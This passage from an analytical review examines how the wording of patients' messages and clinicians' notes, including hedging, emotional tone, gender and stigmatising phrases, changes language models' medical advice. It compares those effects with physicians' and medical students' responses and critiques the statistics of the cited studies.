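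Typing errors do not always lower performance much. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, garbled health texts far more heavily, with typing errors, deleted words and words replaced by others that sound alike. In 56% of the 270 combinations of model, task and type of change, performance either improved or fell by less than 5%. Deleted words, which remove information, did the most harm. These were overall scores on tasks such as classifying medical abstracts, so some answers could have become right and others wrong without changing the score. Together, the two results suggest that advice to a particular patient changes more easily than a model's average performance.

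### Whether the advice moved towards less care

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a "7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions" for all nine rewrites. In the paper, that figure covers changes in either direction, and the rates for changes towards self-management ranged from 1.0 to 6.5 points.

Even those rates don't show the overall direction, because other patients moved the opposite way. The net effect can be worked out from the table. Subtracting the reduced-care rate from the shift rate leaves the increases in care, and subtracting it again gives the net change:

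$$\text{net change towards more care} = \text{shift rate} - 2 \times \text{reduced-care rate}$$

This assumes that resampling moves as many patients towards more care as towards less. Hedged messages made the models slightly less likely to tell patients to manage at home, a net shift of 9.8 − 6.0 = 3.8 points towards more care. For "colorful" wording, the increases and reductions almost exactly cancel.

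Recommendations to visit followed a different pattern, falling under all nine rewrites. By the same calculation, the two tone rewrites had some of the smallest effects, with hedging cutting these recommendations by 2.9 points and "colorful" wording by 2.1, while lower case cut them by 6.4 and extra spaces by 7.0. If there was a tendency towards less care, almost any change to the text produced it.

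One possible explanation for why hedging reduced both self-management advice and visits is that the models more often asked for further information or told patients to phone their clinic, which would count as neither. The margins of error are also wide enough that the 3.8-point difference could be due to chance.

Gourabathina and colleagues write that their aim is "to demonstrate that responses change under perturbation", and they do not claim that the responses change in a reliable direction. Their abstract does say that accuracy suffered "in ways that reduce care allocation to patients", but the more cautious statement fits the figures better. It also fits a second paper by Gourabathina and colleagues. *Sense and Sensitivity* found that a newer set of models tended to recommend unnecessary care, and often did so more after rewrites.

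### The small model and the conversations

Llama-3-8B made mistakes when it rewrote the messages. In one published example, it was supposed to remove the gender of a 51-year-old woman with melanoma, but it left "Gender: male" in her record. The researchers say they checked the rewrites by hand, but this error suggests that they missed others.

The same model extracted the decisions from the replies, and models may misread medical advice. *Evaluating Differences in GPT-4 Treatment by Gender in Healthcare Applications* (2025), a master's thesis by Eileen Pan, a co-author of the study, compared human and language-model grades of GPT-4's answers to medical questions. The grades diverged, particularly on errors and on how urgent the advice was. Yes-or-no decisions are easier to extract than urgency, so the problem may be smaller in the message experiment.

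Gourabathina and colleagues also tested whether the models reached the right diagnosis in 1,333 exam-style cases. They presented the cases in four formats: a plain description, a conversation in which the doctor asks one question, a longer conversation, and a summary of the longer conversation. They left out the hedged and "colorful" rewrites because clinicians, not patients, had written the cases. Of the remaining rewrites, adding exclamation marks was the closest to emotional wording. It lowered accuracy by 5.2 to 7.6 points depending on the format, while the others lowered it by 6.3 to 9.1 points.

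The average loss was 7.5 points when the models read the case as a plain description and between 6.9 and 7.6 points in the conversational formats, so the paper's figures don't show that these problems are worse in conversation, as it describes them. The paper did not test what happens when a real patient hedges throughout a long exchange.

### Women and men

The rewrites affected advice to women more than advice to men. Under most rewrites, advice about whether to come in for a visit changed more for women. The rewrites removed a recommendation to come in for more women than men, and did so wrongly for more women. Advice about self-management varied more for men overall, but the rewrites still moved a larger share of women towards managing at home, including women whom clinicians thought needed care. The paper highlights an increase of about 7% in errors for female patients when extra spaces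 were added. MIT News reports this as a general result, without mentioning the spaces.

This comparison is limited because the women and men in the two datasets had different illnesses, and the women may have had more of the borderline cases in which a small edit changes the answer. The gender swap avoids that problem by comparing each case with itself, and swapping gender did change the advice. But the published rates combine women rewritten as men with men rewritten as women, so we can't tell from them which gender the models favoured.

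Pan used matched pairs of questions that differed in the patient's gender. GPT-4's answers to women more often recommended supportive resources, while its answers to men more often advised emergency care. The difference followed the patient's *original* gender, which suggests that GPT-4 was responding to something other than the stated gender, perhaps how women wrote or what they wrote about. If it was what they wrote about, some of the difference may have been appropriate.

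Gourabathina and colleagues looked for this kind of indirect effect by removing the patients' gender and asking each model to guess it. The advice differed between patients the models guessed were female and those they guessed were male. Even the best model was right only 55% of the time, so the guesses were only weakly related to the patients' actual gender. In the cancer cases, GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the patients it guessed were female. It may have treated cases as less urgent when it guessed the patient was female, or it may have guessed "male" whenever a case sounded urgent.

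Hedging could be part of this, since the researchers chose the words for both tone rewrites from earlier work on language associated with women's writing. They didn't report whether adding "maybe" and "sort of" made a model more likely to assume the writer was a woman. Testing that would be easy and would show whether hedging and gender bias are partly the same problem.

### When the clinician expresses the doubt

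Models used in hospitals often get a patient's symptoms from a clinician's notes, which may cast doubt on what the patient reported. *Beyond Words*, an article on teaching medical students to write notes, compares writing that a patient came in "with 10/10 pain" to writing that he came in "stating he has 10/10 pain". The first phrase presents the pain as a fact, while the second makes it sound like a claim the writer may not believe.

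Doubt of this kind is one form of stigmatising language, which judges, blames or discredits the patient. A large study cited in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* found stigmatising language in 42.8% to 59.1% of some types of hospital note.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested whether it changes models' decisions. Specialists wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then prepared 21 stigmatising replacements for each note, seven of each type:

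- Doubt: "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" in place of "still has 10/10 pain".
- Blame: "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" in place of "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed".
- Maligning: "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" in place of a count of his pain crises and the treatment they usually need.

The researchers inserted between 1 and 21 of these phrases at a time. They also varied the patient's name, age, race and other characteristics to produce 128 versions of each note, for a total of 1,920 queries per model and condition. The nine models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all much newer than GPT-4. The researchers set the temperature to zero and turned step-by-step reasoning off or to its minimum.

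Each model chose among four treatment plans. The least intensive scored 0, two intermediate plans scored 50 each and the most intensive scored 100. For the man with sickle cell disease, the plans ranged from ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller, to a large dose of the opioid hydromorphone.

All nine models moved towards less intensive care. A single stigmatising sentence produced a statistically significant change, and the scores fell further as more were added. Doubt lowered the scores more than blame or maligning did. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, which has no objective test to confirm what the patient reports, and smallest for sickle cell disease. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed the most and GLM 5.0 the least. The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's age, race or gender.

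Huang and colleagues also gave the models a ten-item questionnaire that measures clinicians' attitudes, such as how much they respect a patient and whether they think he exaggerates. Scores fell sharply for every model and every condition, and blame lowered them most. Huang and colleagues infer that the notes had worsened the model's underlying picture of the patient. The answers could equally be a model's prediction of what a clinician would say after reading such a note, so the treatment decisions are better evidence.

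The direction of the effect is clearer here than in the experiment on patients' messages. Huang and colleagues did not compare the stigmatising notes with neutral paraphrases, but random rewording would be unlikely to shift nine models' answers in the same direction, and by more with each added sentence. The main limit on generality is the use of only four underlying cases, since the 128 versions of each change who the patient is but keep the same medical problem.

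A harder problem is that some replacements changed the facts. "Frequently overuses" is a different claim from "sometimes requires more", and a careful doctor might reasonably give a smaller dose of opioids after reading it. In the cirrhosis notes, "has remained abstinent from alcohol for the past 18 months" became "claims to have remained abstinent". Abstinence can affect whether a patient qualifies for a liver transplant, one of the decisions the model had to make. A clinician who writes "claims" may have a reason to doubt the patient or may just be prejudiced, and the model can't distinguish the two.

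A lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse care, because the scale measures how much treatment a model chose, and the most intensive plan isn't always the right one. Still, replacing "has" with "insists" adds no medical finding, and wording that expressed doubt reduced treatment the most. Experiments that Huang and colleagues cite found that human physicians also treat patients less aggressively after reading stigmatising notes, so the models may have learned this pattern from human writing.

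None of this shows that a patient's own hedges would have the same effect. A patient who writes "I think it gets worse on the stairs" is unsure of one detail, whereas a clinician who writes "he claims it gets worse on the stairs" is questioning the patient's credibility.

### Rewriting the note before deciding

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the model that had shown the largest effect in each condition. The first, raising the model's reasoning setting to high or maximum, reduced the effect but did not remove it. It helped much less when a note contained many stigmatising phrases.

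The second remedy had the model rewrite the note in neutral language, then make its decision from that version. The instructions, which clinical experts helped refine, defined doubt, blame and maligning, and told the model to keep every relevant clinical fact and add nothing. Rewriting did worse than extra reasoning, and neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise stigmatising language even while it influences them. But the model rewriting the notes also had a task it could not fully complete. The neutral sickle cell note explains that the man had trouble getting to an appointment because he had moved and had to push his wheelchair three blocks from the bus stop. The stigmatising note mentions the wheelchair and the three blocks but says only that he "no-showed". A model that isn't allowed to add anything can change "no-showed"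 to "missed", but it can't restore the reason.

Better instructions or a different model might still improve the result. Huang and colleagues tested only one rewriting prompt, and they always had the model rewrite its own input because they thought hospitals would rarely run a second model just to clean up notes. Teenu Xavier and colleagues found that language models show promise at spotting stigmatising language, and that their accuracy depends heavily on the model's size, the temperature, the prompt and the type of note, according to George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* (2026).

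## Comparisons between models and clinicians

A model that changes its advice when a patient sounds alarmed may be responding as a doctor would. Clinicians are less consistent than one might hope, so judging whether models are unusually sensitive to wording requires comparing their responses with clinicians' responses to the same patients.

### How doctors respond to a patient's manner

Birdwell (1993), in *Evaluating Chest Pain*, showed internists one of two videos of an actress describing chest pain. She used the same script in both, but was businesslike in one and "histrionic" in the other. The interviewer's questions appeared only as text on the screen. Half of the doctors who saw the businesslike patient suspected a cardiac cause, against 13% of those who saw the histrionic one. Doctors put the businesslike patient's chance of coronary artery disease at 20% and the histrionic patient's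 at 10%.

Both groups then received the same laboratory results, and their estimates of her risk no longer differed significantly. But 93% of the doctors who had seen the businesslike patient wanted further cardiac tests, against 53% of those who had seen the histrionic one. The experiment was small, with only 44 doctors, and about 15 watched each video because some read a transcript instead.

A gap of 40 percentage points is far larger than any effect of tone in the experiments on patients' messages. However, the actress could also use her voice and face, which are absent from the typed messages a chatbot reads.

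Written descriptions of a patient's behaviour also affect doctors' diagnoses. In *Why patients' disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning* (2017), 74 internal medicine residents diagnosed eight written cases in which only the patient's behaviour varied. Schmidt, Van Gog and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 63 trainee family doctors and six conditions in *Do patients' disruptive behaviours influence the accuracy of a doctor's diagnosis?* (2017). According to Management in Practice, the difficult patients in that experiment were aggressive, questioned the doctor's competence, ignored advice or acted utterly helpless. The doctors were 42% more likely to misdiagnose them in complex cases and 6% more likely in simple ones. Extra time to reflect improved the diagnoses but did not make up for the effect of the behaviour.

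Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, later gave the cases from both experiments to two versions of ChatGPT. These are the percentages of correct diagnoses:

| Cases | Patient | Residents | ChatGPT 4.0 | ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family medicine | Neutral | 64 | 67 | 67 |
| Family medicine | Disruptive | 54 | 50 | 67 |
| Internal medicine | Neutral | 51 | 63 | 63 |
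| Internal medicine | Disruptive | 41 | 50 | 50 |

ChatGPT 4.0 lost somewhat more accuracy than the residents, but the difference was not statistically significant. One experiment had six cases and the other had eight, so each drop in ChatGPT 4.0's accuracy amounts to one more wrong diagnosis. Schmidt and colleagues submitted the cases 50 times, which shows how consistently ChatGPT answers them but not how well it would do on others. Both versions of ChatGPT are also long out of date.

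Doctors respond to emotional patients in different ways. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, a review, describes a study in which ten physicians watched videos of consultations and thought aloud. The physicians felt less certain and wanted more information, including extra tests, when the patient was emotionally volatile and also spoke limited English. In a similar study of 25 physicians, some dismissed the patient's volatility and others thought it might be useful.

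Some of this is sensible. General practitioners interviewed for *GPs' reasons for referral of patients with chest pain* became more suspicious of serious disease when they believed the patient tended to play down symptoms. They could make that judgement because they knew the patient. A chatbot responding to someone for the first time can't tell whether the person has mild pain or habitually understates it.

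Anxiety may also make diagnosis harder. In *Predictive ability of an early diagnostic guess*, general practitioners' first guess about a patient's chest pain matched the diagnosis a year later in 51% of cases, and in 63% of those where the patient did not express anxiety. The study was observational, so the anxious patients may have had conditions that were harder to recognise.

Clinicians are therefore an imperfect standard for models, because a model that responded to a dramatic patient as Birdwell's internists did would also be wrong.

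### Medical students as the comparison

For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues assembled 800 texts and had people and models read them. Five hundred were versions of 100 pat
messages, 50 from the cancer set and 50 from Reddit. Each message appeared in five versions: the original, one with the gender swapped, one with the gender removed, one with "uncertain" wording and one with "colorful" wording. The other 300 texts were 100 exam-style cases, each in three formats. The models were the same four as in *The Medium is the Message*.

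The human readers, called clinicians in the paper, were 36 medical students in the United States, a third of them in their first or second year. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case. Their agreement was only modest, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement that low makes it hard to measure how wording affected the students. If half of all answers are "yes" and kappa is 0.3, two students who read the same message will disagree about 35% of the time. Different students read the original and the rewrite, so many of their answers would have differed even without rewriting. A second group reading the originals would have provided a resampling baseline for people, but there was none.

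The mutual information scores that Gourabathina and colleagues rely on don't support their conclusion that tone and gender influence models more than people. The scores were higher for the students than for the models on nearly every comparison, but mutual information is misleading when answers are as one-sided as the models' were.

Another table in the paper points the other way for "colorful" wording. It gives the percentage of messages on which the majority of students and the majority of models made the same recommendation:

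| Messages | Decision | Original | "Uncertain" | "Colorful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Manage at home | 38 | 54 | 94 |
| Cancer | Visit | 82 | 90 | 92 |
| Cancer | Test, referral or other resource | 68 | 66 | 98 |
| Reddit | Manage at home | 54 | 62 | 84 |
| Reddit | Visit | 70 | 74 | 92 |
| Reddit | Test, referral or other resource | 52 | 58 | 84 |

On the cancer messages, three of the four models hardly ever recommended managing at home. Their answers changed too little to explain why agreement with the students rose from 38% to 94% with "colorful" wording, so the students' answers must have changed. If the majority of models always answered "no" to managing at home, the majority of students recommended it for 62% of the original messages and only 6% of the "colorful" ones. Having different students read the messages would produce changes in both directions, but these changes were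 overwhelmingly towards more care. On this evidence, "colorful" wording changed the students' advice far more than the models'. Hedging had a smaller effect on agreement, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

The students may have been right to change their advice, because these rewrites added substantial content to the original messages. In one original, a 58-year-old woman on chemotherapy says she feels lightheaded and almost passed out that morning, and asks what she can do to feel better. The "colorful" version adds that she is "totally freaked out" and a question about whether she should go to the emergency room. The "uncertain" version is three times as long as the original. It adds that the problem could be nothing, suggests low blood pressure as the cause and asks whether drinking water might help.

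The example is fairly typical. On average, the "colorful" Reddit posts were 45% longer than the originals and the "uncertain" ones were 62% longer. The colorful and uncertain cancer texts were 47% and 56% longer, even though those counts include a medical record that the tone rewrites did not change.

Changing the format of the cases also affected the students' recommendations more than the models'. Gourabathina and colleagues had GPT-4 turn the exam-style cases into conversations between a simulated doctor and patient, and then summarise the conversations. The students recommended managing at home over 30% more often for the summaries than for the original cases, and recommended tests about 20% less often. The models' overall recommendations hardly changed. However, one published summary leaves out the patient's age and sex and the doctor's examination of his scalp. If other summaries lost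 similar details, the models' recommendations might have stayed the same because the models did not adjust for the missing information.

### Ten physicians and milder rewrites

*Sense and Sensitivity* is a much larger comparison, with 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience read 2,454 of these versions, three physicians to each. They agreed far more often than the students had, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) between 0.81 and 0.87. The five models, all well behind those people use now, were GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and MedGemma-27B, which Google built for medicine.

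The tone rewrites were much milder than those of 2025. Gourabathina and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no more than one or two hedges or intensifiers in a sentence, and to avoid capitals and words like "URGENT". They gave it an example based on a Reddit post by a woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. The "colorful" version adds one word, so that her arms "really sometimes hurt". The "uncertain" version changes only her closing question, from "Should I be worried?!" to "I'm not sure if I should be worried?" This change makes her sound calmer as well as less sure, but it seems to give a doctor no reason to treat her differently.

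On the original cases GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians at 90.5%. "Colorful" wording lowered its accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen's by 15.9. The physicians' accuracy fell too:

| Decision | Physicians, all original cases | Physicians, "colorful" messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manage at home | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| Visit | 94.0% | 87.8% |
| Test, referral or other resource | 92.1% | 84.5% |

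According to the paper's appendix, these differences should not be attributed to tone, because the original cases include exam-style cases that were not rewritten in other tones. The exam-style cases made up about two thirds of the original cases that the physicians labelled, and the physicians found them easier than the Reddit posts. The physicians' accuracy would therefore have been lower on the "colorful" messages even if tone had no effect.

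The appendix also gives scores for each set of messages, which allows a fairer comparison. The next table uses only the 165 Reddit and 58 cancer cases that physicians labelled. It shows how many points accuracy fell with each rewrite, averaged over the three decisions. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

| | "Colorful" | "Uncertain" | Gender swapped | Gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 4.9 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
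| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 3.5 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 13.0 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.7 | 14.7 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

The falls in accuracy for GPT-4o and Qwen under "colorful" wording are close to the headline figures, so mixing different cases doesn't explain those figures. But the physicians' average fall shrinks from 6.9 points to 4.9. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen lost at least twice as much accuracy as the physicians under either tone. Llama lost about as much as the physicians under "colorful" wording and more under hedging. MedGemma lost less than the physicians, but it started at only 74% accuracy.

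It is much less clear that tone was responsible. Removing the patient's gender lowered GPT-4o's score as much as hedging did, and lowered DeepSeek's more than either change of tone. Both tone rewrites lowered Qwen's score more than either gender rewrite did, but only by 3 to 4 points, which could easily be chance with 223 cases. Most of the effect seems to come from editing the text at all, as with the typing errors and capitals in *The Medium is the Message*.

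Across all the cases, swapping the gender cut DeepSeek's accuracy on visits from 82.8% to 59.6%. Changing "he" to "she" should not cause such a large drop, which raises doubts about the procedure. The original and rewritten cases may have been run differently in some way that went unnoticed. Running the originals again alongside the rewrites would show whether that happened.

The physicians' drops in accuracy are also inflated. The correct answer for each case was the majority vote of the three physicians who read the original, and the paper scores those same physicians against their own vote, which raises their accuracy on the originals. Suppose each physician has an 80% chance of giving the more common answer to a case. On average, the three will match their own majority 84% of the time, but three new physicians reading the identical text will match it only 74% of the time. Accuracy would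 fall by ten points with no change in the wording. That would explain why the physicians lost about as much accuracy when gender was swapped as when the tone changed. The models didn't help set the correct answers, so correcting this flaw would widen the gap between them and the physicians.

However, the published figures don't quite fit this procedure. The physicians agreed with one another 92.7% of the time on the original cases, so they should have matched their own majority about 96% of the time, but the paper reports 90.5%. Their accuracy is therefore best treated as approximate.

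### Cases where the physicians' advice held

The follow-up analysis by Gourabathina and colleagues compares each rewrite with its own original, using only the cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. The paper's summary averages all four rewrites, but the appendix has the tone results separately. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the three decisions:

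| | All four rewrites | "Colorful" | "Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −3.9 | −5.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −13.7 | −13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −14.8 | −16.2 |

GPT-4o's average fall of 3.6 points understates its response to tone because it includes the gender rewrites, which lowered its score by less than 2 points on these cases. Hedging caused its largest fall, from 96.0% to 86.6% on visits. On tests and referrals, hedging lowered Qwen's score from 93.2% to 72.9%. These results are stronger evidence than the headline figures that the models were wrong to change their answers, because a panel of physicians saw no reason to change the recommendation.

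The physicians' row tells us almost nothing about physicians, because it includes only cases on which their majority stood firm. The number of cases that the filter removed is more informative:

| Decision | Physician majority changed, "colorful" | Physician majority changed, "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| Manage at home | 59 of 223 (26%) | 51 of 223 (23%) |
| Visit | 26 of 223 (12%) | 21 of 223 (9%) |
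| Test, referral or other resource | 32 of 223 (14%) | 30 of 223 (13%) |

Different physicians read the two versions, so ordinary disagreement between them probably explains many of these changes. The gender rewrites, which also covered the exam-style cases, changed the physicians' majority answer in 10% to 23% of cases, depending on the decision.

These counts allow a rough comparison with the models on all 223 cases. The paper doesn't report how often each model's answer changed, but a model's accuracy can't fall by more than the share of its answers that changed. Under hedging, Qwen's accuracy on visits fell by 20 points, so it changed at least 20% of its answers, against 9% for the physicians' majority. GPT-4o changed at least 13%, which is too close to the physicians' figure to be sure of a difference. So there is good evidence that Qwen and DeepSeek are less stable than physicians on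 visits, and weaker evidence for GPT-4o. On managing at home, no model's accuracy fell by more than about 12 points under either tone, so the models may have changed more or less often than the physicians' majority, which changed in about a quarter of cases.

### Less care or more

The two lines of research seem to disagree about whether wording leads to too little care or too much. *The Medium is the Message* emphasises patients who lost care after a rewrite, while *Sense and Sensitivity* emphasises unnecessary care.

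Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each paper counts. The reduced-care rate covers only changes towards less care, while the rate of unnecessary care covers patients sent for care they didn't need. Both rates can rise, as they do when a rewrite simply makes a model less reliable.

Suppose that 150 of 200 patients need a visit. A model recommends one for 140 of them and for 10 of the 50 who don't need one. Rewriting the prompt then reverses each answer with a probability of 10%. On average, 14 of the 140 lose a visit they needed and 1 of the 10 missed patients gains one, so the number missed rises from 10 to 23. Among the other 50 patients, 4 gain an unneeded visit and 1 loses one, so unnecessary visits rise from 10 to 13. Researchers could therefore correctly report that the rewrite led to more withheld care or to more wasted care.

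The scores in *Sense and Sensitivity* make it possible to check whether this happened. Besides ordinary accuracy $A$, the appendix gives balanced accuracy $B$, which is the average of two shares: the needed visits that the model recommended and the unneeded visits that it avoided. If a share $s$ of patients needed a visit, the share of needed visits that the model recommended is

$$R = \frac{A - 2B(1-s)}{2s-1}$$

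and the share of unneeded visits that it avoided is $2B - R$. Always giving the more common answer would be right about 85% of the time on these decisions, so 0.85 is a reasonable value for $s$, assuming that most patients needed a visit.

On that assumption, GPT-4o missed about 3% of needed visits on the original cases and 17% on the "colorful" messages. The share of patients it sent for a visit they didn't need rose from 6% to 36%. With hedged messages, the two error rates were 17% and 29%. The original cases again include the exam-style ones, so part of the rise reflects harder messages, and the exact figures depend on $s$. But both error rates rise for any value of $s$ between 0.7 and 0.9, and the same is true of Qwen and DeepSeek under "colorful" wording. Of the other two models, MedGemma recommended more unneeded visits, and Llama appears to have recommended fewer.

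Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. Under "colorful" wording, only 1.1 of the 6.9 points of change in test recommendations in *The Medium is the Message* were reductions. Most of the change would have been reductions if the 2025 models had already recommended nearly everything, because their advice could then only move towards less care. The medical students recommended more care when they read the heavily "colorful" messages, so heavier rewriting in 2025 doesn't explain the emphasis on lost care either, at least if models respond as people do.

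The question format could matter. In *The Medium is the Message* the models wrote free text and could ask for more information, whereas in *Sense and Sensitivity* they had to answer "yes" or "no" to three questions at once. Gourabathina and colleagues tested part of this in 2025, with the temperature set to zero. Asking the three questions together instead of separately changed 11% to 21% of the answers, depending on the model and the question. On the cancer cases, calling the model an oncologist instead of a physician changed 2% to 16%. Changes this large could easily reverse a net effect of 3 or 4 points. Because the later experiment also used different models and a different rewriter, we can't tell from the published results how much the format contributed.

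The direction may also depend on what the patient hedges. The appendix to *Sense and Sensitivity* describes a patient with stomach pain who ate something spicy and guesses that this is "probably why". In the hedged version, the patient says the food "could be contributing". All five models recommended tests only for the hedged version, while the physicians recommended none for either. The hedge weakened a harmless explanation, which makes a serious one more plausible.

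In another example, a cancer patient reports a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing. The hedged version mentions "some difficulty" and asks whether it is "likely" a side effect of treatment. The physicians recommended a visit and tests for both versions, but four of the five models dropped both recommendations when the question was hedged. This time the hedge made the symptom sound milder and the harmless explanation more probable.

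Two hand-picked examples can't establish a pattern, but the idea would be easy to test. Researchers could sort hedges by whether they weaken the patient's report of the symptom or the innocent explanation for it, then measure how the advice changes for each group. If the two kinds change the advice in opposite directions, an experiment that mixes them could find a small net effect even though individual patients get quite different advice.

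## Tests of commercial chatbots with worried or dismissive messages

Most experiments on patients' messages used models that have since been replaced. In 2026, two groups of doctors tested chatbots that patients were using at the time, through the same websites. One group added a statement of fear to the patient's message, and the other added a remark from a friend or relative who played the symptoms down. Both additions changed some of the advice, but the headline figures make the changes look larger and more one-sided than they were.

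### Fear of treatment and fear of waiting

A brain aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of an artery. It can kill if it bursts, but treatment to prevent a rupture has its own risks, so the choice between treating and monitoring it is often close. The two main treatments are clipping, in which a surgeon opens the skull and closes off the bulge with a metal clip, and coiling, in which a doctor threads fine wire through a blood vessel and packs it into the bulge.

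Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, used the records of 67 patients with unruptured aneurysms from their own hospital service in Melbourne. A team of specialists had recommended monitoring for 49 of them and treatment for 18. The researchers wrote up each case in four versions with the same clinical facts:

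- a third-person description of the kind a clinician would write
- a neutral first-person account
- the first-person account with a closing statement that the patient was anxious about treatment
- the first-person account with a closing statement that the patient was anxious about leaving the aneurysm untreated

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered every version five times, and each chatbot's majority answer was recorded. The table shows how many of the 67 patients each chatbot recommended treatment for, with the number of non-committal answers in brackets.

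| Chatbot | Third person | First person, neutral | Afraid of treatment | Afraid of no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29 (0) | 29 (0) | 29 (1) | 32 (0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32 (0) | 21 (4) | 24 (1) | 20 (6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 (0) | 24 (4) | 15 (13) | 19 (7) |

None of the three chatbots consistently told patients what they wanted to hear, which would have meant making fewer treatment recommendations to those who feared treatment and more to those who feared going untreated. Gemini made slightly more recommendations in the first case and slightly fewer in the second.

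When a chatbot gave a definite recommendation for both versions of a case, it chose the same option (monitoring, coiling or clipping) 78% to 97% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the versions compared.

Emotion had its clearest effect on Claude. When the patient feared treatment, Claude switched from recommending treatment to a non-committal answer in ten cases and never switched the other way. If these changes were due to chance, they would be unlikely to all go in the same direction (p = 0.002).

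The agreement rates published by Narayan and colleagues imply that, before the patient mentioned any fear, Claude recommended treatment for 12 patients whom the specialists would also have treated and for 12 whom they would only have monitored. Afterwards the numbers were 7 and 8, so the drop was almost as large for treatments the specialists opposed as for treatments they supported. Narayan and colleagues see this change as excessive caution that leaves anxious patients without guidance when they most need it, but their figures make that less certain.

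When the decision to have an operation is close, a patient's fear of it is also relevant. It would be reasonable for a reply to set out both options and ask what worries the patient, but less helpful for it to simply refuse to commit. The non-committal category covers both mixed recommendations and refusals.

### Whether fear moved the advice away from the specialists

Narayan and colleagues also compared each change in a definite recommendation with the specialists' choice. Across the two kinds of fear and the three chatbots, 10 changes went towards that choice and 18 went away from it.

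That accurately describes the 28 changes, but it is weak evidence of a general tendency. If changes were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five. Even that test overstates the evidence, because the chatbots already agreed with the specialists on whether to treat in about three quarters of the neutral first-person cases. Changing a few answers at random would therefore tend to reduce that agreement.

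The count also records a move away from the specialists' advice whenever a chatbot changes its answer to an option they didn't choose. For example, if the specialists would only monitor a patient and a chatbot switches from clipping to coiling, it counts as a move away, even though both answers wrongly recommended treatment and the second spares the patient open surgery. The count includes only definite recommendations, so it leaves out Claude's ten non-committal answers.

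Switching from the third person to the first alone had a larger effect than adding fear. The switch changed 38 definite recommendations, or about 20%, across three comparisons, one for each chatbot. Of these changes, 20 were towards the specialists' choice and 18 were away from it. Adding fear changed 28 recommendations, or about 8%, across six comparisons.

Some effects of the switch went in only one direction. Gemini withdrew a recommendation to treat in seven cases and added none. Among patients for whom the chatbots recommended treatment in both versions, GPT-5.4 moved seven from clipping to coiling and Gemini moved six, and neither moved any from coiling to clipping. This may be because the models interpreted the third-person version as a doctor's question and the first-person version as a patient's. The best treatment for an aneurysm doesn't depend on who asks, though it makes sense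 to explain it differently to a patient.

The study has no baseline for how often answers change when the same prompt is run again, so some of the 28 changes under anxiety would probably have happened without any change of wording. Taking the majority of five answers reduces random variation but doesn't remove it. If a chatbot recommends treatment for a patient 90% of the time, two batches of five answers will have different majorities only about 2% of the time. If it recommends treatment 60% of the time, as is more likely when the decision is close, they will differ 43% of the time. The researchers could estimate the baseline from the runs they already have.

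Fear may also have affected how the chatbots presented their advice. When the patient feared going untreated, 85% of Gemini's replies opened with empathy, compared with 40% when the patient feared treatment. The replies that opened warmly also used the most confident language and were among the least hedged. Narayan and colleagues worry that this combination could make patients too ready to accept the advice. That is plausible, but they did not show the replies to patients. They also analysed the language only for the two anxious versions, so it can't be compared with the language of replies to a neutral version.

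### A friend or relative who isn't worried

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Within weeks, the company reported that about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing the chatbot two days after the launch for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

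The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added measurements such as blood tests. Each of the resulting 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender and in whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. Half the variants also included a remark that anchored the chatbot on someone else's view, such as a friend or relative minimising the symptoms. The researchers ran each of the 960 prompts once, and ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency department now.

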